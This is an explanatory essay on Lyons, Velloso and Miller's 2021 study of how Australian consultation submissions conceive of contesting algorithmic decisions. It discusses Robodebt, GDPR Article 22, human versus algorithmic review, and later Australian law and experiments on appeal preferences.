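# "Conceptualising Contestability" by Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021): how people and organisations think algorithmic decisions should be contested

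## What the paper studied and what its evidence can show

*Conceptualising Contestability*, by Henrietta Lyons, Eduardo Velloso and Tim Miller (2021), studies what people and organisations have in mind when they ask for a way to challenge decisions that involve algorithms. The three University of Melbourne researchers published it in the proceedings of CSCW, a conference on computer-supported cooperative work. They analysed 65 written replies to an Australian Government consultation on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Respondents disagreed about what contestability is, but broadly saw it as a way to protect individuals. Most pictured it working like existing appeals against human decisions.

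Contestability is the ability to contest, appeal or challenge an algorithmic decision, meaning a decision about a person that a computer system makes or helps to make. The decision subject is the person the decision affects. The decision maker is the organisation that makes the decision or deploys the system.

### Why contesting algorithmic decisions became an issue

Concern about contestability grew out of cases in which people could not properly challenge decisions. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a proprietary system to score its teachers and ended some contracts based on the scores. Seven teachers and their union sued. They argued that they could not "meaningfully challenge" the dismissals because the company behind the system treated its equations, source code and decision rules as trade secrets, according to *What is the law when AI makes the 'decisions'?* (2021) in Pursuit,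 the University of Melbourne's research magazine. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented in-person exams, the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set students' final grades. It dropped those grades after protests, and one of the main complaints was that students had no way to appeal.

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme matched welfare payments to tax returns and sent people letters pressing them to disprove debts. Lyons and colleagues note that recipients could take a debt notice to a tribunal, but Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre at the University of New South Wales, described the scheme as having "no functional appeals process". The two accounts are compatible because recipients had a formal right of review that many never used.

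Lyons and colleagues also draw on research into how appeals work in practice. The AI Now Institute, a research body in New York, documented US state governments that failed to tell people about an algorithmic decision, explain it adequately or say how to appeal. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about content moderation. Many of the 230 who had appealed against a removal or suspension had trouble doing so. Platforms often gave no instructions, and users complained of getting no reply.

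The best-known legal response is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. In cases of consent or contract, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

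Article 22 leaves open how a person is to contest a decision. Official guidance points to internal review, in which the body that made the decision reconsiders it, but does not specify how. Bayamlioğlu, in *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation*, treats the right as a due process provision, which affects how much an organisation must disclose. The European Court of Justice has added to the right's meaning in two rulings made since Lyons and colleagues published. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, report that in December 2023 the court, ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, read the word "decision" broadly in the context of credit scoring. They also cite the court's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling of February 2025 in connection with the view that Article 22 supports a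 right to an explanation, which in turn helps people to contest decisions.

### What researchers already meant by the word

Before turning to their own data, Lyons and colleagues review the meanings that contestability had in academic writing before 2021. In human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computer systems, it mostly meant that an expert user could question a system's output and correct it. For example, Tad Hirsch and colleagues worked on a tool that rates how psychotherapists conduct their sessions. Therapists are both the tool's expert users and the people it assesses, and Hirsch's team wanted them to be able to fix errors and record disagreement in case a manager used the score as "a blunt assessment tool". Few decision subjects are in that position, since someone who has just lost a benefit payment, for instance, usually has neither the expertise nor access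 to the system.

Legal scholars started instead from the GDPR right to contest a decision. One of them, Marco Almada, argued for contestability by design, which means building a system from the start so that people can question and correct it, instead of only adding an appeal after the decision. The people the system will affect would take part in designing it. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes a similar division in the later literature, where lawyers write about a right to contest and HCI researchers treat contestability as a property of the design.

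Machine learning researchers contributed the idea of recourse. Berk Ustun and colleagues defined it as a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing inputs they control, and built a tool that lists which changes would work. An applicant refused a loan might learn that paying off a credit card would get the loan approved. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano pointed out that this assumes the refusal was correct. If the lender held faulty or incomplete data, the applicant needs an appeal.

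Freiesleben and colleagues later formalised the difference between recourse and contestability. Let *y* be what the lender cares about but cannot observe, which is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let *d* be the lender's decision, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. In recourse, both values start at 0, so the refusal was right and the applicant has to change her circumstances until both become 1. In contestability, *y* was already 1 when the lender refused her, and she needs evidence to get the decision corrected. Lyons and colleagues use a broader notion than either of these, because their contestability also includes the review process and the avenues open to the person.

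### Principle 7 and the consultation

The consultation document, known as the Discussion Paper, was *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework* (2019), by Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues. They worked with Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, and the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science paid for the work. They used the Houston dispute as one of their case studies and reported that it ended in a settlement and that the district stopped using the system. They proposed eight voluntary principles. Under Principle 7, on contestability, anyone affected by an algorithm must have "an efficient process" to "challenge the use or output of the algorithm".

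The wording varied slightly. The executive summary has "impacts", which Lyons and colleagues quote, while the full statement of the framework later in the document has "significantly impacts". A list of practical tools adds "recourse mechanisms", by which Dawson and colleagues mean avenues of appeal, a looser meaning than in machine learning. In their sample risk table, an application's contestability risk also depends on whether people can opt out. The risk is insignificant if people opt in and can leave without anyone's help, and critical if they can neither opt out nor change the outcome.

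Lyons and colleagues saw an opportunity in this document because, as far as they knew, it was the first AI ethics framework to make contestability a principle in its own right. Other guidelines mentioned contestability, often under fairness or accountability, but gave little detail on what it required. The government had invited companies, lawyers, academics and community groups to comment on the framework, including this principle. Many of those who replied were also likely to have to run processes for contesting decisions one day.

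The final text, in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), kept the principle but limited it to significant impacts, extended it to a "community, group or environment", and called for a "timely" process. The department now describes these principles in the past tense. Their successor for industry, the National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), has six practices, and contestability is a step within one of them. Under that step, organisations should set up channels for challenging AI decisions, with stronger channels where the impact is more serious. For government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Contestability* guidance still gives the subject its own section.

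### How the authors read the submissions

The consultation ran from 5 April to 31 May 2019. Respondents could answer a set of questions online, upload a written submission, or both. The department received more than 130 written submissions, and 116 respondents allowed it to publish theirs.

Lyons, the first author, read all 116 submissions in full and noted the words they used for contestability and recourse mechanisms. The researchers then searched the submissions for a fixed list of terms: "appeal", "recourse", "redress", "compensation", "Principle 7", and any word beginning with "contest" or "remed". Sixty-five submissions contained at least one. They analysed only the passages that referred to these terms.

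Lyons analysed the submissions using the six stages of reflexive thematic analysis, a qualitative method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006. The researcher labels passages of text, groups the labels into candidate themes, and revises the themes against the material. Lyons used NVivo 12, a program for managing such work. She drew the labels from the text instead of a ready-made list, and kept to what the submitters had explicitly written. The method treats labelling as interpretation, so it does not depend on a second researcher reaching the same labels. Lyons, Velloso and Miller also compared sectors, found "no discernible trends", and analysed the submissions as a single body.

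Lyons, Velloso and Miller identified three themes about what contestability is: its nature is disputed, it protects individuals, and it resembles the contesting of human decisions. They also found three requirements for how it could work. Someone has to settle policy questions such as who may contest what; there has to be a process that includes an explanation of the decision and a way to have it reviewed; and that process has to be accessible, consistent with existing law and suited to the context of the original decision.

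### How far the evidence reaches

"Conceptualising Contestability" acknowledges its main limit, which is that its sample does not represent the general public and comes mostly from academia and the private sector. The submitters include Microsoft, Adobe, Telstra and National Australia Bank, as well as universities, law firms and medical colleges. Some community and consumer bodies also made submissions, but the paper says many voices are missing, especially from the vulnerable communities that algorithmic decisions affect most severely.

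This caution deserves more weight than some of the team's looser descriptions of the project. In a workshop paper from the time of the analysis, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, presented the submissions as a way to learn what decision subjects need and what the community expects. The *Pursuit* article also lists the public among the stakeholders whose expectations the team wanted to understand. Submissions from banks and professional bodies are weak evidence of decision subjects' needs or the public's expectations. People with Disability Australia's reply to a more recent consultation, *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), gives some idea of what was missing. Its recommendations include an accessible appeal process for everyone subject to automated decisions, explanations in accessible formats, and a duty to ask people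 whether they can understand those explanations.

The 65 submissions also do not each represent a separate party. The Future AI Forum, hosted by the consultancy KPMG, sent a joint submission for a cross-section of interested parties, including Data Governance Australia, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Australia's Ethics Framework* (2019). KPMG also sent a submission under its own name.

"Conceptualising Contestability" gives no counts for its themes, only describing views as held by "many", "some", "a couple of" or occasionally "a majority" of submissions. This is common in thematic analysis, which aims to describe the range of views, and the paper is presented only as a map of "a minimum range of conceptual debates". But readers can't tell from it how widely submitters held any one position. The lack of a trend by sector is also hard to interpret without counts, and because 65 submissions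 make for small groups once divided by sector.

The keyword filter excluded 51 of the 116 published submissions. Lyons had read the submissions in full beforehand, which makes it less likely that the search missed an important term, but the search terms did not include "challenge", the verb in Principle 7, or "review", "complaint" or "dispute". The filter would have excluded a submission that discussed complaints handling or independent review without using any of the search terms. The submission from ACCAN, a consumer body for communications, may be an example. ACCAN describes its brief submission as a call for consumer safeguards, enforcement and more consultation with consumers, all of which bear on the theme of protection, but it is not among the 65 that remained. It may have contained none of the search terms, or it may never have been published online.

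The consultation questions affect what the evidence can show as much as the filter does. Respondents could comment on Principle 7, but no question mentioned it. The department asked whether the eight principles were the right ones, whether they reflected Australian values, and whether the proposed tools would help organisations apply them. Much of what submitters wrote about contestability was therefore said in passing. Most submitters who accepted it as a principle gave no reason, and those who did not mention human review or the form of an appeal were not necessarily indifferent to them.

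Later consultations asked about contestability more directly. The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission Use of ADM by Government* (2025) replies to a paper in which the Attorney-General's Department asked what safeguards should let people challenge an automated decision after an agency has made it. Later consultations also drew more submissions. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023) counted over 500 submissions to that year's consultation on responsible AI, 448 of them published, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* page reports more than 300 submissions on its proposals for high-risk AI.

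Researchers disagree about whether the paper offers empirical evidence. Lyons and colleagues call their material "empirical data". Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) write in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that the paper rests on "theoretical claims without empirical grounding", as does a framework that Kars Alfrink and colleagues built from a literature review.

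The criticism by Yurrita and colleagues is fair if it means that the paper lacks evidence from decision subjects. Their next sentence supports that reading, since it says there is little insight into which elements of these frameworks decision subjects need, and they themselves interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Taken literally, the criticism is too harsh, because "Conceptualising Contestability" coded documents that other people had written for another purpose, followed a stated procedure, and reported views that the researchers did not choose. The submitters were mostly setting out how contestation ought to work, and many wrote as prospective decision makers with an interest in the answer. Their submissions are therefore good evidence of the positions organisations took in a 2019 policy debate, but poor evidence of what a person facing an adverse decision would need or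 use.

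## Is contestability a principle, a tool or a protection?

Some submitters who supported Principle 7 valued contestability for its own sake, while others valued it for what it adds to accountability, fairness or autonomy. Submitters broadly agreed that it protects individuals, but Lyons and colleagues used Robodebt to question how much protection an appeal provides.

### An end in itself or a means

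John Harvey argued for contestability as an end in itself. He wrote that in a democracy, power over other people's lives should be "openly reviewable, transparent, accountable, explicable, and contestable". On this view, an organisation that makes an important decision about a person owes them a chance to challenge it, even if it was right.

The Automated Society Working Group at Monash University called contestability "crucial" because without it, failing systems can go unnoticed for long periods. Lyons and colleagues group this submission with Harvey's, but its argument is a more practical one about results. If regular audits exposed failing systems more reliably than appeals did, the Monash group's reasoning would favour audits.

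A joint submission from the Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University said that transparency, explainability and contestability are "all entailed by accountability" and matter only to the extent that they contribute to it. By that standard, a complaints form is worthless, however easy it is to fill in, if it never leads anyone to correct a mistake or answer for one.

The Gradient Institute, a research body, tied contestability to autonomy instead. It described contestability, recourse and redress as "merely" opportunities that people can use for their own benefit. It added that people will not benefit equally, because some have less knowledge, time or money.

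Published ethics guidelines are just as divided. Lyons and colleagues cite a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 guidelines, at least 15 of which dealt with contestability, redress or remedy. Some made it a separate principle, while others attached it to another principle.

Lyons and colleagues conclude that contestability matters for several reasons, and they do not choose between these positions. They still argue on practical grounds for listing it as a separate principle, because a decision maker cannot then easily leave it out. If contestability were only a means to another principle, the decision maker could substitute a different means. For example, a lender could explain its refusals, say that it has met the principle of transparency, and offer no appeal.

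This is a good argument about how to draft a framework, but it does not settle what contestability is. Someone who sees it only as a tool could still want it listed separately, for the reason Lyons and colleagues give. The argument is also weaker against the Academy's position than against the view that contestability is one tool among several. If accountability entails contestability, a lender that explains its decisions but hears no challenges has not been fully accountable.

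*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), an article in Frontiers in Communication, takes up the distinction, contrasting contestability as an intrinsic democratic value with contestability as an instrument for justice and autonomy. It says the second view is held "far more often", citing Lyons and colleagues. That may be true of the wider literature, but Lyons and colleagues reported only that "many" submissions took each side, which doesn't show that the second view was more common.

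The article itself leans towards treating contestability as a tool. It takes accountability to mean that a system's decisions follow certain standards, and contestability to be how people hold someone responsible when decisions fail to meet them. It also argues that the system's operator should have to show that a contested decision was fair, so that the person contesting it does not have to prove otherwise.

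### What protection would require

The case for contestability as a protection rests on unequal power. The organisation that makes a decision usually knows far more about it than the person affected, and submitters thought AI would widen the gap. The Monash group described a new "digital divide" between those with access to the database and processing power and those without. Keith Dodds Consulting argued that this imbalance makes easy appeals essential.

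Trade secrecy adds to the problem, as it did for the Houston teachers. A person who cannot find out how a system reached its result has little basis for challenging it. Several submitters therefore wanted new laws to limit the use of proprietary rights to keep systems secret.

Many submissions also wanted contestability to be legally enforceable. The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, wrote that there can be "no proper form of contestability without enforceability". Otherwise, organisations could ignore whichever principles they chose without consequence. This also weakens the practical argument for making contestability a separate principle, because decision makers can skip even a prominent principle if the framework is voluntary.

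Even a binding principle could leave open how people contest a decision and on what grounds. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises the work of the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, who distinguish rules from standards. A rule sets out details such as notice and deadlines in advance, while a standard states only that people may contest and leaves the details for later. Kaminski and Urban also ask whether the law ties the process to substantive rights, which give a person grounds for winning. Principle 7 promised an "efficient process" but specified neither the details nor the grounds.

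Many submissions argued that a process for contesting decisions was not enough without redress, such as a new decision, compensation or a reversal of the decision's effects. Otzma Analytics complained that the Discussion Paper stressed recourse but said little about what "actual teeth" regulation might have.

KPMG's Future AI Forum objected on different grounds, writing that the onus "shouldn't rest solely with victims" and that organisations should look for harm themselves and put it right. Some harms are also very hard for the person affected to detect. An applicant who is refused a loan cannot tell from her own case whether the lender refuses people like her more often, or whether the training data were skewed. Submitters therefore proposed audits, monitoring, freedom of information and independent oversight alongside appeals. The Australian Library and Information Association wanted oversight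 to become a ninth principle.

### Robodebt as a test case

Lyons and colleagues use Robodebt as their main example to test the idea of protection. The government took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights it used to calculate welfare payments. Suppose someone earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging would show an income of $500 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the system could treat part of her benefit as an overpayment. She would then have to prove that she did not owe the money, although the law put the burden of proof on the government.

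Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, but the government kept the scheme running. According to Lyons and colleagues, it only conceded that the scheme was unlawful after a class action began.

Later evidence supports most of this account and shows how large the scheme was. Terry Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) draws on the public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. At its height it produced about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year. The total cost of repayments, cancelled debts and settlements has reached A$2.4 billion.

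Carney gives a different account of how the scheme ended. He attributes the finding that it was unlawful to *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about one person's debt that the Federal Court decided in November 2019. The class action then won compensation for the much larger group. An individual challenge could therefore end the whole scheme, but only once it reached a court.

The tribunal cases had no such effect. About 210 of the tribunal's first-level decisions went against the scheme, but the government kept sending out debt notices. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and ruling, but the government did not appeal any of the decisions. The Royal Commission found that this was deliberate, because a ruling at the higher level would have threatened the whole scheme.

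Carney calculates that only one in 2,000 Robodebt decisions reached external review by the tribunal. The figure doesn't show how many people objected, because nobody knows how many asked for an internal review and then gave up. He suggests three reasons why it is so low. People had to go through two rounds of internal review first, the law defined a reviewable decision narrowly, and the department often avoided making the final decision that people needed before they could go to the tribunal.

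Robodebt is weaker evidence about opaque machine learning. Carney thinks it a stretch even to call the scheme automated decision-making, because the government had mostly removed the human investigators from an existing data-matching process. The calculation was simple enough to explain in a paragraph, although officials kept its details secret. A system that even its developers struggle to explain would be even harder to contest.

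### A last line of defence, or a right

Lyons and colleagues conclude from Robodebt that contestability can protect people but should be "the last line of defence". They would rather organisations design systems lawfully from the start and consult the people they will affect. They also warn that an appeals process can become an excuse for careless design. The AI Now Institute found that US governments had resisted oversight and reform by arguing that their ordinary appeals processes would correct any errors.

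They instead think of contestability as a right, through which people exercise autonomy over decisions that matter to them. They cite the history of the GDPR in support. Its predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, also restricted fully automated decisions, partly out of concern that automated profiling would leave people with less influence over decisions about them.

If contestability is a protection, an appeals process has to catch errors and prevent harm, whereas if it is a right, the process has to be open to everyone in practice and has value even when the original decision was correct. Robodebt met neither standard. The Gradient Institute's difficulty remains even if contestability is a right, because people with little time or money will still find the process harder to use.

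Earlier experimental evidence also suggests that offering an appeal may do little for people's sense of control. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios report a large online experiment on appeals against social media moderation. Compared with offering no appeal, none of the appeal designs they tested improved participants' views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their feeling of control. In their written appeals, participants objected to the decision itself, but also to the use of automation, the system's inconsistency and the aim of moderating content.

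The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that appeals fail to correct errors. A removed post also matters less to most people than a welfare debt. But the result suggests that letting people object through a form may not make them feel fairly treated, especially when their complaint is about the system as a whole.

### What became of the demand for enforceability

The government did not make the principle enforceable. The final 2019 text and the 2025 guidance for industry that replaced it are both voluntary. From November 2024 to January 2025, the Attorney-General's Department consulted on rules for automated decisions by government agencies, and work on the rules was still under way in May 2026.

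A binding duty on automated decisions starts on 10 December 2026 under the Privacy Act, but it does not give people a right to contest them. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, states in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) that the duty creates "no right to contestability or to request information, and no obligation to notify".

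The duty applies to government agencies, organisations with a turnover above A$3 million and some others, if they use personal information in a computer program that makes, or substantially contributes to, a decision with significant effects on someone. Their privacy policies must list the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decisions involved. The regulator's final guidance, announced in the OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), is also about what a privacy policy must contain.

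The OAIC's *Chapter 1 APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* uses the example of Glowride, a rideshare company whose program can suspend customers' accounts. A suspension could be serious for someone who depends on the service to reach medical appointments. If the duty applies, Glowride has to mention this kind of decision in its privacy policy. The duty does not require the company to tell the customer that a program suspended her, or to reconsider the suspension. If the policy left this information out, she could complain about the omission, but that would not be an appeal against the suspension.

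The Law Council of Australia has repeated its 2019 demand in response. In *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), it describes the new duty as one of disclosure, notes that most people do not read every privacy policy that affects them, and calls for a binding framework. It contrasts the duty with the rights in Article 22 of the GDPR. The Law Council had proposed aligning the wording with that article while the bill was before parliament, but parliament passed the provision unchanged.

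Australians can still contest some automated decisions under other laws. The OAIC notes that they can challenge government decisions, whether or not a computer made them, through tribunals, courts and the Ombudsman, and can take complaints of unlawful discrimination to the Australian Human Rights Commission. These routes don't cover every decision by a private company. Western Australia has gone further than the federal government. Since July 2026, bodies covered by its privacy law have had to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how they use automation, and let people ask for human intervention.

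The most direct response to Robodebt has been reform of the tribunal system. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in 2024. It can publish anonymised reasons for its rulings, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers, agencies or an advisory council. When the president refers a problem to the council, the agency has three months to report what it has done. Carney considers this a real improvement for individuals, but notes that nothing guarantees an agency will fix the underlying fault.

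The early record is mixed. After a 2024 tribunal ruling that officials had apparently allocated a person's income to the wrong fortnights, the government suspended recovery of the affected debts. But tribunal reviews did not reveal that another automated system had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments since April 2022. The responsible department eventually found the problem and paused the cancellations.

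## Should a human review the decision?

Most submitters wanted people to contest algorithmic decisions the same way they already contest human ones. Lyons and colleagues found that a majority envisioned an appeal after the decision, outside the system that made it, and many stressed that a person should review it. Few asked whether procedures designed to catch human mistakes would also catch a computer's.

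The Law Council of Australia described one route for contesting government decisions and another for company decisions, both following existing practice. Someone contesting a government decision would ask the agency for an internal review, then go to an independent regulator, and finally seek judicial review. Someone contesting a company's decision would start with the company's internal dispute resolution process, then go to an independent regulator.

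The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists took the same view of medicine. Patients can already complain to a health ombudsman or to AHPRA, the national regulator of health practitioners. The college argued that these bodies have experience with "the complexities and sensitivities of health" and should remain the main place for complaints about medical care. One advantage is that patients would not have to work out whether the doctor or the software missed a tumour before knowing where to complain.

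National Australia Bank wanted the same rules on accountability and liability for human and AI decisions. The University of Queensland's Centre for Policy Futures asked why it should matter who or what had made a decision, as long as its basis was sound and people could appeal.

A few submitters looked beyond existing procedures. Deakin University thought people might need new institutions where they could challenge an algorithm's design, individually or as a group. The AI Now Institute considered building due process into the systems, which is close to contestability by design. Some health organisations suggested that clinicians could dispute an AI system's output within the system.

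### What the existing kinds of review can do

*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) uses Australian administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions about individuals, as a model for contesting algorithmic decisions. This law provides several kinds of review. In merits review, the reviewer looks at the facts, law and policy, asks whether the decision was right, and can replace it. The agency usually does this itself first, and an external tribunal may do it afterwards. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the agency made the decision lawfully. It cannot substitute its own decision, but it can order the agency to decide again.

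Suppose an agency refuses a woman a licence because a program gave her a high risk score based on someone else's criminal record. A merits reviewer could correct the error and grant the licence. A court would not consider whether she deserved the licence. It could send the case back if the law required an official to use judgement and the official had simply followed the score, but the agency might then lawfully refuse her again.

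A person can seek review only if the decision affected her, and the tribunal can hear her case only if legislation gives it the power. She can ask for a statement of reasons, which sets out the agency's findings of fact, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision. Lyons and colleagues doubt that an opaque system, or an official relying on one, could easily produce such a statement. They add that an ombudsman can investigate systemic faults that individual reviews may miss.

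Submitters saw drawbacks in both internal and external review. An organisation is often best placed to reverse its own decision, but Adobe warned that compulsory internal review could burden small businesses. Courts are independent, but submitters described them as expensive and inefficient, and described legal aid services as underfunded and overworked.

Existing law may not be enough, even for government decisions. Huggins (2021) argues that automation has opened gaps between Australian administrative law and the way agencies now make decisions, and that keeping those decisions contestable will take both new regulation and changes in legal doctrine, including in judicial review. The Law Council's sequence for government decisions ends in judicial review, so it depends on those changes.

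### For and against a human reviewer

Anand Tamboli of KNEWRON Technologies claimed that everyone has a right to "a final determination made by a person". The academics Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller wanted a right to human review even when a person had made the final decision with help from an AI system. This right would apply when an official approves a computer's recommendation. The GDPR's wording on "solely" automated decisions doesn't cover that case if the official is genuinely involved.

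Lyons and colleagues add two arguments for human review from the academic literature. It arguably respects the dignity of a person whose life the decision affects, and it serves as quality control, since computers cannot yet reliably find faults in their own systems.

National Australia Bank objected that when a person remakes a contested decision, the process is open to "undue bias" and may not be reproducible. Two reviewers could reach different answers on the same facts. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to human review of human decisions. Other submitters worried that reviewers would tire, become complacent or be unable to keep up with demand.

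Scale is a much smaller problem if people review decisions only on appeal. If a proper review took half an hour, checking all 20,000 debts from one of Robodebt's peak weeks would take roughly 10,000 hours, or about 263 full-time staff working 38 hours a week. If one recipient in twenty appealed, reviewing only those cases would take 500 hours, or about 13 staff. *How AI Can Learn From the Law*, a journal article on combining human expertise with AI, proposes that a human expert review a case only on appeal. However, nobody would then check the wrong decisions that people do not appeal against.

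Almada, who advocates contestability by design, has suggested that a "trusted third party algorithm" could carry out the review. It could check whether a system had followed its decision rules without revealing how the system works, which would protect trade secrets, and it could work as fast as the system it was checking. Lyons and colleagues expect a reviewing algorithm to attract the same objections about dignity, autonomy and fairness as the original system.

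A program that checks whether a decision followed the rules will not detect that a rule is wrong. An automatic check of Robodebt would have approved any debt for which the system had done the income averaging correctly, and so would a human reviewer told to apply the same rule. The reviewer's authority to question the rule therefore matters at least as much as whether the reviewer is human.

Most submitters did not define the reviewer's authority. Lyons and colleagues ask whether a human reviewer would check only the input data or also how the algorithm works, and whether the reviewer would make a completely new decision. If the reviewer does make a new decision, someone has to say which rules she should follow and whether she may use the information the algorithm used. The same questions apply to an algorithmic reviewer, and in their workshop paper Lyons and colleagues also ask whether it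 would simply reach the same decision again. The same model run again on the same data normally would. To reach a different decision, a reviewer needs new information, different rules or a different way of weighing the evidence.

### Why submitters chose familiar processes

Lyons and colleagues offer several explanations for the preference. Existing processes may be the best available. Submitters may also have liked them because they were familiar (the mere exposure effect), or may have anchored on what they knew and been unable to imagine an alternative. The call for human reviewers in particular may reflect distrust of algorithms, and also a degree of "humanity-fetishism", the belief that human decision makers are special. Lyons and colleagues cite the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson for this idea.

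The submissions cannot show which explanation is right, because most submitters did not compare a human reviewer with any alternative. The word "fetishism" also implies that the preference has no good basis, but some submitters gave reasons. The radiologists, for example, made a practical argument based on the experience of particular institutions.

The consultation may have influenced the replies, a possibility Lyons and colleagues do not discuss. Submitters who had just read about "avenues for appeal" in the Discussion Paper had reason to write about appeals and little reason to write about system design. The researchers' keyword filter would then have been more likely to select passages that used the vocabulary of existing procedures. The majority for existing processes is therefore weaker evidence of a considered preference than it appears.

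### What people choose when they have a choice

Lyons and colleagues later studied individuals' preferences in experiments. The first, in *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022), was a conjoint experiment on how people would want an algorithmic decision about them to be reviewed. The options differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took.

In a conjoint experiment, participants repeatedly choose between options whose features vary at random. Suppose 100 people each make ten choices between two review processes, for a total of 1,000 choices and 2,000 processes. Half the processes use a human reviewer and half use an algorithm. Independently of that, half take a week and half take a month. Participants pick 650 of the 1,000 human reviews and 350 of the 1,000 algorithmic ones. Because the other features vary at random, they balance out, and having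 a human reviewer raises the chance that people choose a process by 30 percentage points, from 35% to 65%. If participants pick 560 of the one-week reviews and 440 of the one-month reviews, the shorter wait raises that chance by 12 points.

These figures help estimate how people would trade speed for a human reviewer, which a simple survey question would not. If the two effects can simply be added, people would choose a slow human review over a fast algorithmic one about 68 per cent of the time (50 + 30 − 12). The method is also useful when there are too many combinations for people to rank. An experiment on university admissions that Lyons and colleagues published in 2025 varied five attributes, which would make 32 possible processes even with only two versions of each.

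In the 2022 experiment, participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick result. In a separate survey question, they rated human review with participation as the fairest process. In their explanations, they mentioned dignity and being properly understood, but also the likelihood of a favourable outcome.

Lyons, Miller and Velloso then examined this last reason in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023). They proposed that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of winning, and that they expect a human to be easier to influence than an algorithm. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued interacting with a reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure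 the reviewer understood them.

The result fits the theory but does not prove it. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a desire for control, so another trait could explain the link. Influence and understanding are also hard to separate. An applicant who tells a reviewer that her income fell because she was in hospital is both trying to change the outcome and giving the reviewer a fact the reviewer needs.

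Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers* suggests that the preference for humans depends on other factors. Price, accuracy, stakes and speed were among those that mattered most, while privacy made no meaningful difference. The research studied who makes the initial decision, but the same considerations could apply to reviews. Someone who needs an answer before a house sale falls through might accept an algorithmic review that she would otherwise refuse.

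### Whether human involvement makes a process seem fairer

People may choose a human reviewer when comparing two options, yet rate a process with human involvement no fairer than one without it. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 267 people recruited online. Each read about a bank refusing a loan to Kim, a fictional applicant, and then rated the fairness of the process. The researchers randomly varied whether the bank explained its decision, whether a human oversaw it, whether Kim could contest it and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

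Human oversight made no detectable difference to how fair participants thought the procedure was (*p* = 0.95). The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about seven times more likely if oversight had no effect than if it had one. But the experiment tested a limited kind of oversight, in which a bank employee looked only at cases where the algorithm's confidence was low.

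The chance to contest the decision mattered, unlike in Vaccaro and colleagues' experiment on social media appeals. It accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in procedural fairness ratings that the other factors left unexplained. The two results may differ partly because of the questions participants were asked. Yurrita and colleagues measured procedural fairness by averaging seven items, one of which was about whether the decision could be corrected. The chance to contest had by far its largest effect on that item, which is close to asking participants whether they had noticed the appeal.

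Appeals improved ratings less when participants were asked whether Kim had a voice in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement that Kim had a voice was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new human reviewer. Even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice.

The two kinds of appeal did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness (*p* = 0.45). This is weak evidence against the preference for human reviewers, because the appeals also differed in whether Kim could take part. Kim could object and supply new information in the appeal to the same system, while in the appeal to a human, a new reviewer decided afresh using only the information Kim had already given. Participants in the 2022 experiment wanted both a human reviewer and a chance to take part, and each appeal here offered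 only one of them, so the two advantages may have cancelled out. The human appeal did score higher on whether the process was ethical, although the researchers had not planned that test.

Participants' comments were also divided. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more human involvement, whether or not their scenario already included oversight, and 13 said that a human should always make the final decision. But 47 said that leaving humans out could make the process faster, and 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias.

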